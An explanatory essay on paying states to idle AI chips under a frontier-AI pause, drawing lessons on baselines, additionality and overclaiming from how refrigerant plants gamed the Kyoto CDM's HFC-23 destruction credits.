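# Paying states to idle AI compute: perverse incentives and the HFC-23 precedent

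## How paying for a shutdown can reward the activity being shut down

Suppose governments agree to halt the development of more powerful AI for several years, and an international fund pays each state a fixed monthly sum for every AI chip it switches off. A state with 100,000 chips collects ten times as much as a state with 10,000. If ministers expect the fund to open next year, they have a reason to buy chips this year. An official who can pass off an empty server rack as a full one also has a reason to do so. The fund is meant to shrink the computing that goes into AI, but its payment rule rewards states for having more chips. Economists call this a perverse incentive, a reward that leads people to do more of what the payer wants to reduce.

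Compute here means the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, together with the data centres and power that run the chips. Training is the long computation that creates or improves a model, and inference is running a finished model to answer its users. Because chips differ in speed, researchers count them in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single NVIDIA H100, a common data-centre chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the unit at 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. It puts the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each.

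A frontier AI pause is an agreed halt to training models more capable than the best existing ones. Most treaty proposals set the limit by the amount of computation used in training, and the thresholds collected in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. For compensation, the threshold matters less than what happens to the chips. Under one option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, companies would have to use all their compute for inference, so the chips would continue to bring in revenue. At the other extreme, *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that if states did not trust the technical means of monitoring each other's chips, they might, as a last resort, power the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it.

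Idle compute means installed AI chips that the owner keeps but does not use, either at all or for the purposes the pause forbids. *The Closing Window* counts full shutdown as a much more expensive form of restraint, because a chip that is switched off loses all of its earning power, while one that may still serve customers loses only part of it.

That expense is the first reason someone might want a pause fund, a hypothetical international fund that compensates states for AI computing capacity they stop using under a pause agreement. Owners cannot simply cancel what they have ordered. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it non-cancellable. Those figures come from an opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, which argues that such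 commitments create a powerful incentive against any pause. A company that owes money for machines it may not run would probably ask its government for relief, and the government could raise the request in the negotiations.

The second reason is that some states see little benefit for themselves in a pause. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) describe how leading AI states could tie access to AI's benefits, including cash transfers, to compliance with safety rules. Scher and colleagues would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would keep economic sanctions in reserve.

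The largest players may not need to be paid. Scher and colleagues expect states to join once they understand the danger, and a government that fears advanced AI gains from a pause whether or not anyone reimburses it. Compensation matters most where that fear is weak or where the losses fall on people who do not share it.

### Where pause compensation stands in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government has agreed to a pause, and no pause fund exists. In September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying America must stay ahead of China. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed pacing frontier development but conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable. The most detailed recent plan is the "hardwired pause", under which chipmakers would produce only chips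 that cannot practically train new models, for perhaps ten years. William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, Berkeley professors who helped write the plan, explained it in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Holliday thought the hardest part might just be the political willingness to do it.

The agreements that governments reached that autumn deal with other matters. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) affirms that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. The developers who joined undertake to disclose known risks and provide ways to interrupt their models, but Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or sanctions regime. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed in November, protects the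 supply chains that AI depends on, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). On 3 December American officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord and discussed external auditors, board committees and internal controls, with deadlines at the end of December and January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

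The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a US Senate bill introduced by Bernie Sanders, would freeze the building and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes laws on safety and on sharing the gains from AI. Owners would receive nothing for the delay. One condition for lifting the freeze is a ban on government subsidies for AI data centres built or upgraded afterwards.

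No known published plan would pay states for idle chips by a stated formula or buy the chips back from them. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, makes the closest proposal. If automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would give AI companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. Those incentives would go to firms for changing how they use their resources, not to states for leaving capacity idle. Any claim about how a fund that pays states to pause would work is therefore an inference from economics, published pause proposals, and other schemes that paid someone to stop.

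### Baseline and additionality

Schemes of this kind share a measurement problem. Suppose a water company offers households a rebate in a dry year for every litre they save over the summer. To count the savings, it needs a baseline, the level of activity it assumes would occur without the payment. So it uses each household's consumption in May.

One family spends every August abroad, so it uses almost no water that month and collects the biggest rebate in the street. The family would have gone away without the rebate, so its saving lacks additionality, the requirement that a paid-for reduction would not have happened without the payment. Next door, someone who heard about the scheme in April leaves the sprinkler running through May, which raises his baseline and therefore his apparent summer saving. The conservation scheme has increased the district's water use.

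The company's mistake was hard to avoid, because a baseline describes a summer that never happened. No meter can measure it, and the people who know most about it profit from exaggerating it. A pause fund would likewise have to estimate how much compute a state would have run without the fund. Chips already sitting in a warehouse for lack of electricity would fail on additionality, like the family on holiday, because they would have been idle anyway. A shipment brought in a month before the count, because of the count, would inflate the baseline as the sprinkler did.

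### When adding a unit pays

A simple comparison shows when the sprinkler is worth running. Let *s* be the payment per unit per month, *T* the number of months for which the owner expects to receive it, *R* the residual value of the unit when the payments end, and *c* the cost of adding it. Adding one more unit pays when

*sT* + *R* > *c*.

The unit can be a chip, a fishing boat or a tonne of waste gas. If the payment is uncertain, *sT* is its expected value, so a one-in-four chance of 40 months' payments counts as ten months' worth. A fund could therefore affect purchases before any treaty exists, if buyers think one is likely enough. For chips the owner already has, *c* has already been spent, so paying to idle them may be wasteful but does not cause them to exist.

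Tom's Hardware (2026) puts the lease of an H100 at $2.80 an hour on a one-year contract, or about $2,040 a month. If a fund used that rate to measure lost income, the owner would recover the chip's $31,000 purchase price in a little more than 15 months, even if the chip were then worthless. A ten-year pause at the same rate would bring in about $245,000 per chip. With the discount of around 43 per cent that Tencent reportedly obtained on a large lease from Oracle, recovering the purchase price would take about 27 months.

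These figures are rough. The purchase price leaves out the building, networking and power connection, so the true *c* of a new working installation is higher. The lease price includes electricity and upkeep that a switched-off chip does not need, so it overstates what the owner loses. An ageing chip would also rent for less each year, and a fund could pay well below the lease rate. The calculation shows only that payments near market value could cover the purchase price within a pause of ordinary length.

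Paying less runs into a second constraint. Call the income an owner gives up each month, after running costs, *y*. If the payment is the only thing that persuades the owner to switch off, *s* has to be at least *y*. To avoid rewarding new purchases, *sT* has to stay below *c* − *R*. Both conditions can hold only if *yT* is less than *c* − *R*, in other words if the chip would not have earned back its loss of value during the pause. In a boom, people buy chips precisely because they expect them to earn that back. A single rate for every chip, old or new, would then either be too low to win over the owners or high enough to make buying more worthwhile. (A state that wants the pause for its own safety would accept less than *y*, which loosens the constraint.)

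If a claimant can fake a unit, *c* is only the cost of faking it. Suppose a false inventory entry and a dead circuit board cost $2,000 together. A single month's payment at the lease rate above would cover that. The fake has almost no residual value, but the claimant hardly needs any to profit. The deterrent is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty, which also belongs on the cost side of the comparison.

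### Building, overstating and threatening

The inequality covers two ways a recipient might respond to a payment but not a third, and the three require different remedies.

A state paid to idle its AI chips might buy more of them to collect more money, and it could do so without breaking any rule. This is a problem for a pause because the extra chips would remain after the payments stopped, leaving the world with more capacity for training AI than it would otherwise have had. Inspectors could do little about it, since the chips would be real and an accurate count would include them.

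When a state overstates its capacity, it adds no machines, but the fund pays for capacity that does not exist or never worked, and its register of who holds what becomes unreliable. The usual fear in arms control over AI is the opposite, that states will conceal chips. Scher and colleagues predict that China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips. A payment per declared chip would add a motive to declare too many. The same government could have both motives, and might hide a few thousand good chips for its own use while billing the fund for several thousand that do not run.

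The remaining response is to threaten to resume unless the payments continue or rise. Neither a ban on paying for new chips nor a better audit would prevent this, because the chips can be both old and genuine. The threat is strong because of the risk of breakout, a party's sudden resumption of forbidden AI development before others can respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that breakout time is too short if a pause leaves chips in existence. They estimate that if states decommissioned the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a country a decade or more. A state with a large idle stock could resume much sooner and could demand payment for not doing so. At every renewal, it can compare a month of payments with what a month of resumed activity would bring, including military and commercial advantage as well as rent. A larger stock strengthens the threat,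 so a state that expects to bargain later has another reason to build up its stock now.

The standard precedent comes from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22, a process that also produces HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, as waste. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), the Kyoto Protocol scheme that issued carbon credits for emission cuts in developing countries, gave these factories credits for destroying HFC-23, and the credits came to be worth more than the refrigerant. The scheme rewarded reductions without penalising increases, and the factory owners controlled how much HFC-23 there was to destroy because they decided how much refrigerant to make.

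## How HFC-23 credits became worth more than the refrigerant

HFC-23 is a byproduct of making HCFC-22, which is used in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, and as the raw material for Teflon. Factories make HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform, which has three chlorine atoms, with hydrogen fluoride using an antimony catalyst. Fluorine atoms replace the chlorines one at a time. Replacing two produces HCFC-22, but some molecules lose the third chlorine as well and become HFC-23, for which there is only a small market.

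The two gases are easy to separate because they boil at different temperatures. Irving and Branscombe's *HFC-23 Emissions from HCFC-22 Production*, a background paper for the official guidance on national greenhouse gas inventories, puts the boiling point of HFC-23 at −82°C, about 40 degrees below that of HCFC-22. When the factory cools the mixture, HFC-23 remains a vapour and leaves through a vent. Factories in developing countries released it into the air, which regulators allowed because it is not toxic. Over a century, a tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

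How much HFC-23 a factory makes depends on how its operators run the reactor. Higher pressure and more catalyst both increase the waste-gas ratio (the tonnes of HFC-23 formed per tonne of HCFC-22 produced), and the catalyst's age also affects it. Irving and Branscombe put the upper bound at 3 to 4 per cent for plants that had made no effort to reduce the ratio, and the usual range at 1.5 to 3 per cent for those that had. The American chemical company DuPont reduced its ratio to 1.3 per cent. Operators had their own reason to keep the ratio low, because each molecule of HFC-23 could have been a molecule of saleable refrigerant. But Mushkolaj (2004), in *Call for inputs on AM0001*, a consultant's memorandum, noted that the most profitable operating conditions may differ from those that produce the least waste.

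Burning the gas is simple. The factory heats it with air and steam to more than 1,200°C and neutralises the resulting acids with lime. In tests at one plant, this destroyed over 99.996 per cent of the HFC-23. *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005), a technical paper by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), estimated the cost at $4 to $6 per kilogram of HFC-23. That is 34 to 51 US cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

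### From burned gas to carbon credits

The Kyoto Protocol limited emissions only for industrialised countries. Those countries and their companies could buy CDM credits instead of cutting emissions at home. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent in another gas. Every project had to follow a methodology, a set of rules for measuring its reductions. The CDM's Executive Board approved the first methodology, AM0001, in July 2003. The developers of a project at Ulsan in South Korea had proposed it for burning HFC-23.

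The version in the CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* starts with the tonnes of HFC-23 that a plant burns in a year. Two flow meters measure the gas, and the lower reading counts. The plant subtracts any amount that national law already obliges it to burn, multiplies the remainder by 11,700, and deducts the greenhouse gases that the burning itself causes:

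credits = (HFC-23 burned − HFC-23 that the law requires the plant to burn) × 11,700 − emissions from burning

Where no law restricted HFC-23, the baseline was that the plant would have released all of it, so every tonne burned earned credits. The emissions from burning hardly mattered, since they came to only 3 or 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent per tonne of HFC-23.

A plant that makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year at a waste ratio of 3 per cent has 300 tonnes of HFC-23 to burn, which earns 3.51 million credits. The prices in the table come from *The CDM* (2008), a law review article by Michael Wara of Stanford: €10 for a credit, €1.60 for a kilogram of refrigerant and about €0.09 for burning the waste from that kilogram. The second column repeats the calculation for a plant that makes the same amount of refrigerant with half the waste.

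| | Ratio of 3% | Ratio of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 burned | 300 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
| Credits earned | 3.51 million | 1.755 million |
| Income from credits | €35.1 million | €17.6 million |
| Cost of burning | €0.9 million | €0.4 million |
| Refrigerant sales | €16 million | €16 million |

(Much of the cost of an incinerator is fixed, so €0.4 million is probably too low for the cleaner plant.)

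At an HFC-23 by-product rate of 3 per cent, the credits bring in more than twice as much as the refrigerant. Even at 1.5 per cent they bring in slightly more. At the 3 per cent plant, credits earn as much as the refrigerant once the credit price reaches about €4.60, so the imbalance did not depend on an unusually strong carbon market.

The difference between the columns is the plant's reward for running the reactor badly. It earns another €17.5 million a year by making 150 extra tonnes of waste. Based on the molecular weights, the material in that waste could have made about 185 tonnes of HCFC-22, worth some €300,000.

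A plant could also earn more from credits by making more refrigerant, unless the rules prevented it. Each extra kilogram of HCFC-22 would bring in €3.42 from credits after the cost of burning the HFC-23, and making it presumably cost less than the €1.60 selling price. The owner could therefore make a profit even if no one bought the refrigerant and the plant released it into the air.

*The Curious Case of HFC-23*, by the American environmental group the Natural Resources Defense Council, points out that credits for gas that factories made just to burn raised total emissions. The buyer used each credit to justify a real tonne of emissions elsewhere. If the factory had never made the extra gas, the buyer would have had to cut its own emissions or find another credit.

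### Wara's estimates and the early credit market

Wara had first set out the problem in a 2007 *Nature* commentary, *Is the Global Carbon Market Working?* According to SourceWatch's *Clean Development Mechanism and HFC-23 destruction*, he estimated that the equipment to destroy the gas would cost about $100 million, while the credits would cost $6 billion. In Marketplace's *Greenhouse gas cuts hurt by loophole leak* (2007), he said the scheme was funnelling developed countries' money for cutting emissions in poorer countries into this one industry.

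In his 2008 article, Wara put the cost of burning all the developing world's HFC-23 at about $31 million a year. He expected industrialised countries to pay between €250 million and €750 million a year for it through the CDM. That range may be too low, because the 19 plants in the scheme were expected to earn about 82 million credits a year, worth some €820 million at €10 each. Wara acknowledged that the CDM had found a very cheap way to cut emissions and that, within a few years, it had brought in nearly all of the developing world's HCFC-22 production as of 2005. But he objected that buyers were paying the going rate for carbon dioxide to remove a gas that cost almost nothing to burn.

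By the start of 2008, HFC-23 projects had received 55 per cent of the 103 million credits that the board had issued. They were expected to supply only about 22 per cent of the credits from all projects in the pipeline by 2012, but they received credits earlier because large chemical firms had the money and staff to get through the paperwork sooner than small wind or hydroelectric schemes. By May 2011 the 19 HFC-23 projects had received 288 million credits, about half of all those issued, according to Carbon Market Watch (2011), a group that campaigned for tighter rules. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016) put their share of credits over the scheme's life at one-third.

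### The original safeguards

The board recognized the danger before it issued any credits. Two plants, one in the Indian state of Gujarat and the other at Ulsan, applied to join in August and September 2004. That September the board suspended AM0001 and asked for comments. *Submission to the CDM Executive Board on HFC-23 CDM projects* (2004), from the German research institute Öko-Institut, warned of the consequences for the climate and the ozone layer. HCFC-22 damages the ozone layer, and governments had agreed to phase out most uses of it under a separate treaty, the Montreal Protocol. Credits that made HCFC-22 more profitable to produce would therefore work against that treaty.

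In April 2005 the secretariat published its own calculation showing that, even at $5 a credit, a plant would make a profit of about $1.50 by destroying the waste HFC-23 from each kilogram of HCFC-22. The refrigerant itself sold for $1 to $2 a kilogram.

By then the board had decided on tighter rules. A plant could join only if it had operated for at least three years between the start of 2000 and the end of 2004. This set a cut-off date, after which newly built capacity earns no payment. The rules also capped the amount of refrigerant that could count towards credits at the plant's highest annual output in its three most recent years up to the end of 2004. They capped the ratio of HFC-23 to refrigerant at the plant's lowest annual figure over the same years or 3 per cent, whichever was lower. A plant without adequate records had to use 1.5 per cent.

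Suppose the plant in the table made 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant in its best year and never had a ratio below 3 per cent. It could earn credits on at most 300 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, even if it expanded refrigerant production to 15,000 tonnes. The UNFCCC secretariat concluded that the revision would largely remove the incentive to produce more than in 2004. That seems right for production beyond a plant's record year. In 2010 a spokesperson was still defending the scheme on these grounds in Inside Climate News' *China, India Opposed To Closing $5 Billion Loophole in Kyoto Treaty*.

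The limits were ceilings, however, and below them the plant still earned credits only for the gas it burned. If its operators improved the reactor and halved the ratio of waste gas to refrigerant, they lost €17.5 million a year. If demand for refrigerant fell to 7,000 tonnes, they had good reason to keep making 10,000. The safeguards discouraged a plant from exceeding its past output and waste but rewarded it for maintaining them. Plants did adjust both in response to the credits.

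The choice of years was another weakness, because AM0001 had been public since July 2003 and production until the end of 2004 could still raise a plant's limit. Some factories could also switch between HCFC-22 and CFCs, an older family of refrigerants that does more damage to the ozone layer. A later draft of the rules would have converted their past CFC output into an equivalent amount of HCFC-22 and added it to the total, giving them a higher limit than their HCFC-22 production alone justified.

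DuPont had asked the board to credit only what the best plants in the world would emit, which meant a much lower ratio, DuPont's own 1.3 per cent. Project developers replied that their factories could not match that, and the board settled on 3 per cent, roughly the average that plants in developing countries reported. The board had data from only two plants, Gujarat and Ulsan, whose lowest ratios were 2.89 and 2.90 per cent. At DuPont's figure, the plant in the table would have earned only €15.2 million from credits, a little less than from refrigerant sales. The 3 per cent cap stayed until 2011.

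### Whether to admit new plants

The cut-off date left out a growing part of the industry. Developing countries were building new HCFC-22 factories, which would release their HFC-23 unless someone paid them to burn it or a law required it. In *Instrumentation of HFC-23 emission reduction from the production of HCFC-22*, a report for a Dutch government research programme, Wartmann, Hofman and de Jager (2006) thought that growth in production could add emissions equivalent to 90 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2015. China wanted the CDM to admit the new factories, but the European Union opposed this.

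Opponents feared that firms would build factories to earn the credits, and they expected production to move abroad. The large producers in industrialised countries already burned their HFC-23 voluntarily and sold no credits for it. If credits helped a new factory abroad to undercut them, credit buyers would be paying for destruction that had previously cost them nothing, and would use the credits to emit more at home. The Montreal Protocol added to the concern because it was due to freeze developing countries' HCFC production at the 2015 level, so every factory that opened before then would raise the level from which the phase-out began.

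Some commenters disputed before the board that production would grow much. Refrigerant makes up less than 1 per cent of the price of a new refrigerator or air conditioner, so cheaper HCFC-22 would sell few additional machines. This is a fair reply to the fear that lower prices would increase demand, but it does not address the case of a factory that can profit without selling any refrigerant.

China proposed admitting a new factory once it had run for three years, provided no law required it to burn its HFC-23 and its owners could show they were meeting real market demand. The demand condition would have been hard to check, because a factory could use its credit income to cut prices and so create the demand. Two environmental networks, the Kiko Forum and the Climate Action Network, saw no workable way to remove the incentive and asked governments to keep new factories out.

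Wartmann and colleagues looked for a way to get the gas burned without making it valuable. One option they favoured was an independent institution that would pay the full cost of burning the gas at every new plant and sell only enough credits to cover its expenses. This comes close to paying incremental cost, the extra cost a recipient bears by complying. Governments did not adopt it. At a conference in Montreal in December 2005, they accepted that credits for new plants could increase production and that the CDM should not cause this. Three years later they had still not agreed on what to do, and new plants remained excluded from the CDM.

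Excluding new factories from the scheme had drawbacks. According to Carbon Market Watch's *Digression*, more than half of the HFC-23 produced in the developing world was still escaping into the air several years after the scheme began. The exclusion also made old factories more valuable than new ones. Carbon Market Watch (2010) warned that owners might keep inefficient plants open for the credits instead of replacing them with cleaner ones. These older plants were likely to be the first to close under the Montreal Protocol.

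### China's levy

China's government took most of the income from HFC credits. Its 2005 rules treated the opportunity to reduce emissions as a state resource but gave each project's owner the reductions it produced, so the state and the owner shared the revenue (Huang 2006, *Implementation of New Clean Development Mechanism Measures*). The state's share was 65 per cent for HFC projects, 30 per cent for nitrous oxide projects, and 2 per cent for the renewable energy, efficiency, methane and forestry projects that it wanted to encourage. Projects that the government had approved before 12 October 2005 were exempt.

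If the plant in the table were Chinese and not exempt, the state would receive €22.8 million a year and the owner €12.3 million. The levy greatly weakened the incentive to make refrigerant for the sake of its waste. After tax and burning costs, the owner would earn about €1.14 in credits per kilogram of HCFC-22, less than the refrigerant's €1.60 selling price. Wara calculated that producing HCFC-22 for the credits alone would make sense again if the credit price rose above €15, although the prices in his table give a figure nearer €14.

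The levy did much less to discourage owners from raising the ratio of HFC-23 to refrigerant. An owner who ran a plant at 3 per cent instead of 1.5 would still earn an extra €6.1 million a year after tax, while giving up refrigerant worth about €300,000.

The Chinese government's 65 per cent share of the credit revenue also gave it a reason to keep the credits coming. A law requiring factories to burn their HFC-23 would have been cheap to comply with, but under AM0001 the gas it covered would have stopped earning credits, and the government would have lost its share. By 2008 the fund that held this money stood at more than $2 billion, according to Wara. The money was meant for sustainable development, but the government had not yet spent any of it. Wara interprets this as Chinese regulators choosing to take a large part of the subsidy when they could have ended it with a rule. The CDM board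 had recognised the general problem and set dates after which projects had to take new national regulations into account in their baselines. In some cases this protected governments that regulated later from losing credits, but it could not give them a reason to regulate.

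## What refrigerant plants did when credits were on offer

The CDM's ceilings on creditable HCFC-22 and on the waste-gas ratio gave refrigerant plants a reason to reach both. In *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, carbon-market specialist Lambert Schneider (2011) analyzed the data that the plants had filed with the CDM. He found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for burning it, and that the CDM's rules appeared to be the main influence on how much HCFC-22 they made.

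Many of the plant-by-plant figures had come out the year before. In March 2010 CDM Watch, the campaign group that later became Carbon Market Watch, submitted *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues*, a request that the CDM tighten its rules. When it was submitted, 17 of the 19 plants in the scheme had received credits. The request drew on an analysis of about 163 monitoring reports, in which plants recorded the refrigerant they had made and the waste gas they had burned. According to ThinkToSustain, Schneider had evaluated the data.

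### Waste ratios at the ceiling

Before credits were available, waste-gas ratios varied widely between plants. In 2003 the Changshu Haike plant in China had a ratio of 1.64 per cent, while another Chinese plant had one of 5.44 per cent. Many plants' ratios also changed considerably from year to year. Once credits were available, the ratio at eleven of the 17 plants settled and stayed at or just above the plant's ceiling, the highest level that could earn credits. The ratios at three more plants moved above and below their ceilings. Another plant's ratio was below its ceiling in the first report and above it in every later one, possibly because the operators had worked out the rules in between.

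Eleven plants are unlikely to have ended up so close to their separate ceilings by chance. The ceiling was the most profitable ratio, since a plant below it lost credits and a plant above it wasted raw material without earning more.

The Changshu 3F plant, a different factory from Haike, shows how closely operators could control the ratio. Its ratio had exceeded its ceiling of 2.88 per cent in 2002, 2003 and 2004, so its project document predicted that it would burn more gas than it could earn credits for. But the ratio was only 2.90 per cent in 2007 and 2.89 per cent in each of the next three years, according to Carbon Market Watch's *Ethically Bankrupt*, a 2010 paper written by another campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency. In this case the ceiling seems to have reduced waste, because gas above it earned nothing. But a plant that can bring its ratio down to within two hundredths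 of a percentage point of a target can probably also stop it from falling further.

The remaining two plants provide the best evidence of what operators did without the incentive. Haike and Mexico's Quimobásicos each made a full year's creditable refrigerant before the year ended and kept producing. For the rest of the year they could earn no credits, whatever their waste-gas ratios, and both plants' ratios fell well below their ceilings.

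Haike earned no credits from December 2008 to April 2009, and its ratio of HFC-23 to HCFC-22 averaged 1.1 per cent in that period. At other times it could earn credits for HFC-23 up to a ceiling of 1.64 per cent, its lowest annual ratio from before the scheme. If the plant could have run at 1.1 per cent all year, about a third of the credits it earned at the ceiling were for gas it would not otherwise have made. Haike expected 3.5 million credits a year, so the excess would be about 1.15 million. *Ethically Bankrupt* claims that Haike received around twice as many credits as it would have at its optimum, which is too high because the ceiling limited it to about one and a half times as many.

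The ceiling was based on the plant's performance in 2003. By 2008 its operators had evidently learned to do better, but under the rules they had a reason to do so only when they could not earn credits.

### Output that followed the crediting year

Refrigerant output followed a similar pattern. The CDM Methodologies Panel's July 2010 *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"* reviewed the monitoring reports and found that twelve plants stopped production when they reached the ceiling for creditable HCFC-22. Six produced more than the ceiling and two produced less.

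The plant at the Zhonghao Chenguang Research Institute in China is the most striking example. It made a fairly steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached the maximum that could earn credits that year. Then it cut production, and in April 2008 it stopped entirely. Production returned to normal each year on 1 May, when the plant's new crediting year began.

The Chinese market makes this unsurprising. In 2008 the price of HCFC-22 there fell from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne, and two factories told a trade magazine that they could not make a profit at that price. Once a plant reached the ceiling, it had to rely on that price alone.

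CDM Watch suggested that the credits had helped push the price down by encouraging plants to produce more than buyers wanted. That is possible, but the price had recovered to about 14,000 yuan by 2010 while the credits continued, so other factors must have affected it too.

The two plants that stayed below their production ceilings could have made more refrigerant to earn more credits, if they had the equipment, but apparently chose not to. CDM Watch thought their owners might not have understood the incentive or not have wanted to exploit it.

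### The World Bank's defence and other explanations

The World Bank had a large stake in the dispute. In 2006 it had contracted to buy almost 130 million credits, for €775 million, from Changshu 3F and another Chinese plant. In August 2010, five days after the CDM's Executive Board ordered an investigation, the Bank published questions and answers defending the projects. *Ethically Bankrupt* quotes several of the Bank's arguments to rebut them.

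The argument that the plants had been running close to their technical capacity is a reasonable explanation for only some of the data. Since the production ceiling was a plant's own past record, a factory that was busy all year could easily finish near it even without credits. Demand for refrigerant was also growing fast in China, where HCFC-22 production rose by some 40,000 to 50,000 tonnes a year over the decade. But the argument doesn't fit a plant that closes for weeks and reopens on the first day of its crediting year, because such a plant has capacity to spare.

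The closure may simply have been for maintenance. Most factories have to stop for it at some point, and a sensible manager would choose weeks when the plant could earn no credits. The timing at Zhonghao Chenguang therefore shows that the credits determined when the plant ran, but it is weaker evidence that they determined how much refrigerant it made over the whole year.

A similar doubt applies to Haike's ratio of 1.1 per cent, since a change in the plant's load or catalyst could have lowered it temporarily. The panel checked the load and found that Haike's output was in its usual range during those months. A fresh catalyst could still explain the dip, and one five-month period cannot show that the plant could have kept the ratio so low all year. But the ratio at Quimobásicos also fell when credits were unavailable, and it seems unlikely that both plants happened to have fresh catalysts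 at those times.

The Bank also argued that plants outside the CDM were dirtier, with an average ratio of 3.7 per cent, which would matter if the credits moved production between factories. Suppose a plant that earns credits at 3 per cent wins an order that would have gone to a rival releasing all its waste gas. If the rival's ratio is 3.7 per cent, the switch prevents more emissions than it earns credits for. If the ratio is 2 per cent, a third of the credits are excess. If the rival is a European or American factory that already burns its waste gas, all the credits are excess.

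Scientists derived the 3.7 per cent from measurements of the atmosphere. They took the total HFC-23 emissions that the measurements implied, subtracted what other countries and the CDM plants reported, and attributed the rest to uncredited plants in developing countries. Their lead author told the Environmental Investigation Agency that they had not tried to verify the ratio at the plants. An error in any of the reported figures could have changed the result a lot. The CDM's panel thought the newer plants outside the scheme probably had lower ratios than those inside it.

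Finally, the Bank cited an unpublished Chinese report to argue that plants did not earn more from credits than from refrigerant. The accounts of two Indian companies suggest otherwise. Gujarat Fluorochemicals reported that credits made up 88 per cent of its revenue in 2007, and SRF reported that they made up 66 per cent of its fluorochemical revenue in 2009. Inside Climate News reported in 2010 that the governments of China and India both opposed closing the loophole. China's government stood to lose revenue from its levy if the loophole closed.

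### Whether the scheme raised total emissions

Even if plants made extra gas for credits, the scheme as a whole might have cut emissions by as much as it claimed. The ceilings stayed fixed for years while the industry grew, so a plant might get no credit for burning gas that it would have released without the CDM. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) compares these uncredited reductions with the excess credits at twelve plants, eleven in China and one in Mexico.

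Three scenarios project what each plant would have emitted without the CDM until 2013, starting from its emissions in 2002. In the low scenario, plants gradually install incinerators of their own accord. In the intermediate one, emissions grow by 4.6 per cent a year until 2008 and then level off. In the high one, emissions keep growing and no one burns the gas. The table compares these projections with the amounts the plants could claim under their actual ceilings, in tonnes of HFC-23 for 2006 to 2013.

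| Emissions without the CDM | Excess credits | Uncredited reductions | Net effect on emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11,484 | 3,507 | +7,977 |
| Intermediate | 5,926 | 5,941 | −15 |
| High | 187 | 34,187 | −34,000 |

Munnings and colleagues favour the intermediate scenario, in which the two errors almost exactly cancel out. They also considered a harsher assumption, that Zhonghao Chenguang and Quimobásicos would have made no HCFC-22 at all without credits. Under that assumption, the intermediate scenario gives a net increase of 2,736 tonnes, equivalent to about 40 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

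Their paper helps correct the claim that most HFC-23 credits were fake. They cite other research showing that plants burned, on average, 20 per cent more HFC-23 than they received credits for. But the near-zero result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. The intermediate rate came from an industry expert's view of what a single plant might achieve, and it doesn't allow for a fall in the waste-gas ratio like the one at Haike.

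The growth assumption is also hard to reconcile with the twelve plants that stopped at their production ceilings. If their operators did not think it worth making more refrigerant once the credits ran out, they would probably not have made more in a world without credits. They might have if credited production had depressed the refrigerant price, but then the CDM was distorting the market in another way. It remains uncertain whether the total effect was to increase or decrease emissions. There is much stronger evidence that individual plants adjusted their operations to earn credits, and Munnings and colleagues accept that the rules encouraged this.

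### The board's review and the 2011 revision

After the panel reported in July 2010, the Executive Board asked it to find out whether plants were making more HCFC-22 or HFC-23 than they would have without the CDM, and whether old plants were staying open for the credits. Three board members demanded a review of the credits that five projects were due to receive. They wanted monthly figures for production and sales since 2000, and asked whether the plants had sold all their refrigerant or had stored or destroyed some of it. By late August the board was holding back more than 9 million credits from six projects. It also suspended the methodology that year.

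CDM Watch wanted to limit credits to a waste-gas ratio of 0.2 per cent, far below what any plant could reach. A plant with a ratio of 3 per cent would have had to burn 15 tonnes of HFC-23 for every tonne that earned credits. CDM Watch calculated that plants would still make money with credits at $1 each, because most had already paid for their incinerators and running one cost about 8 US cents per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent.

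The panel's 2011 draft gave the board a choice between 1 and 1.4 per cent. CDM Watch (2011) objected that even 1 per cent was too generous. In November the board adopted 1 per cent, which cut the creditable gas by about two-thirds for a plant previously at the old limit of 3 per cent. The table applies the options to the plant from the previous section, which makes 10,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year, with credits at €10.

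| Creditable ratio | Annual income from credits | Credit income per kg of refrigerant |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (old limit) | €35.1 million | €3.51 |
| 1% (2011 revision) | €11.7 million | €1.17 |
| 0.2% (CDM Watch) | €2.3 million | €0.23 |

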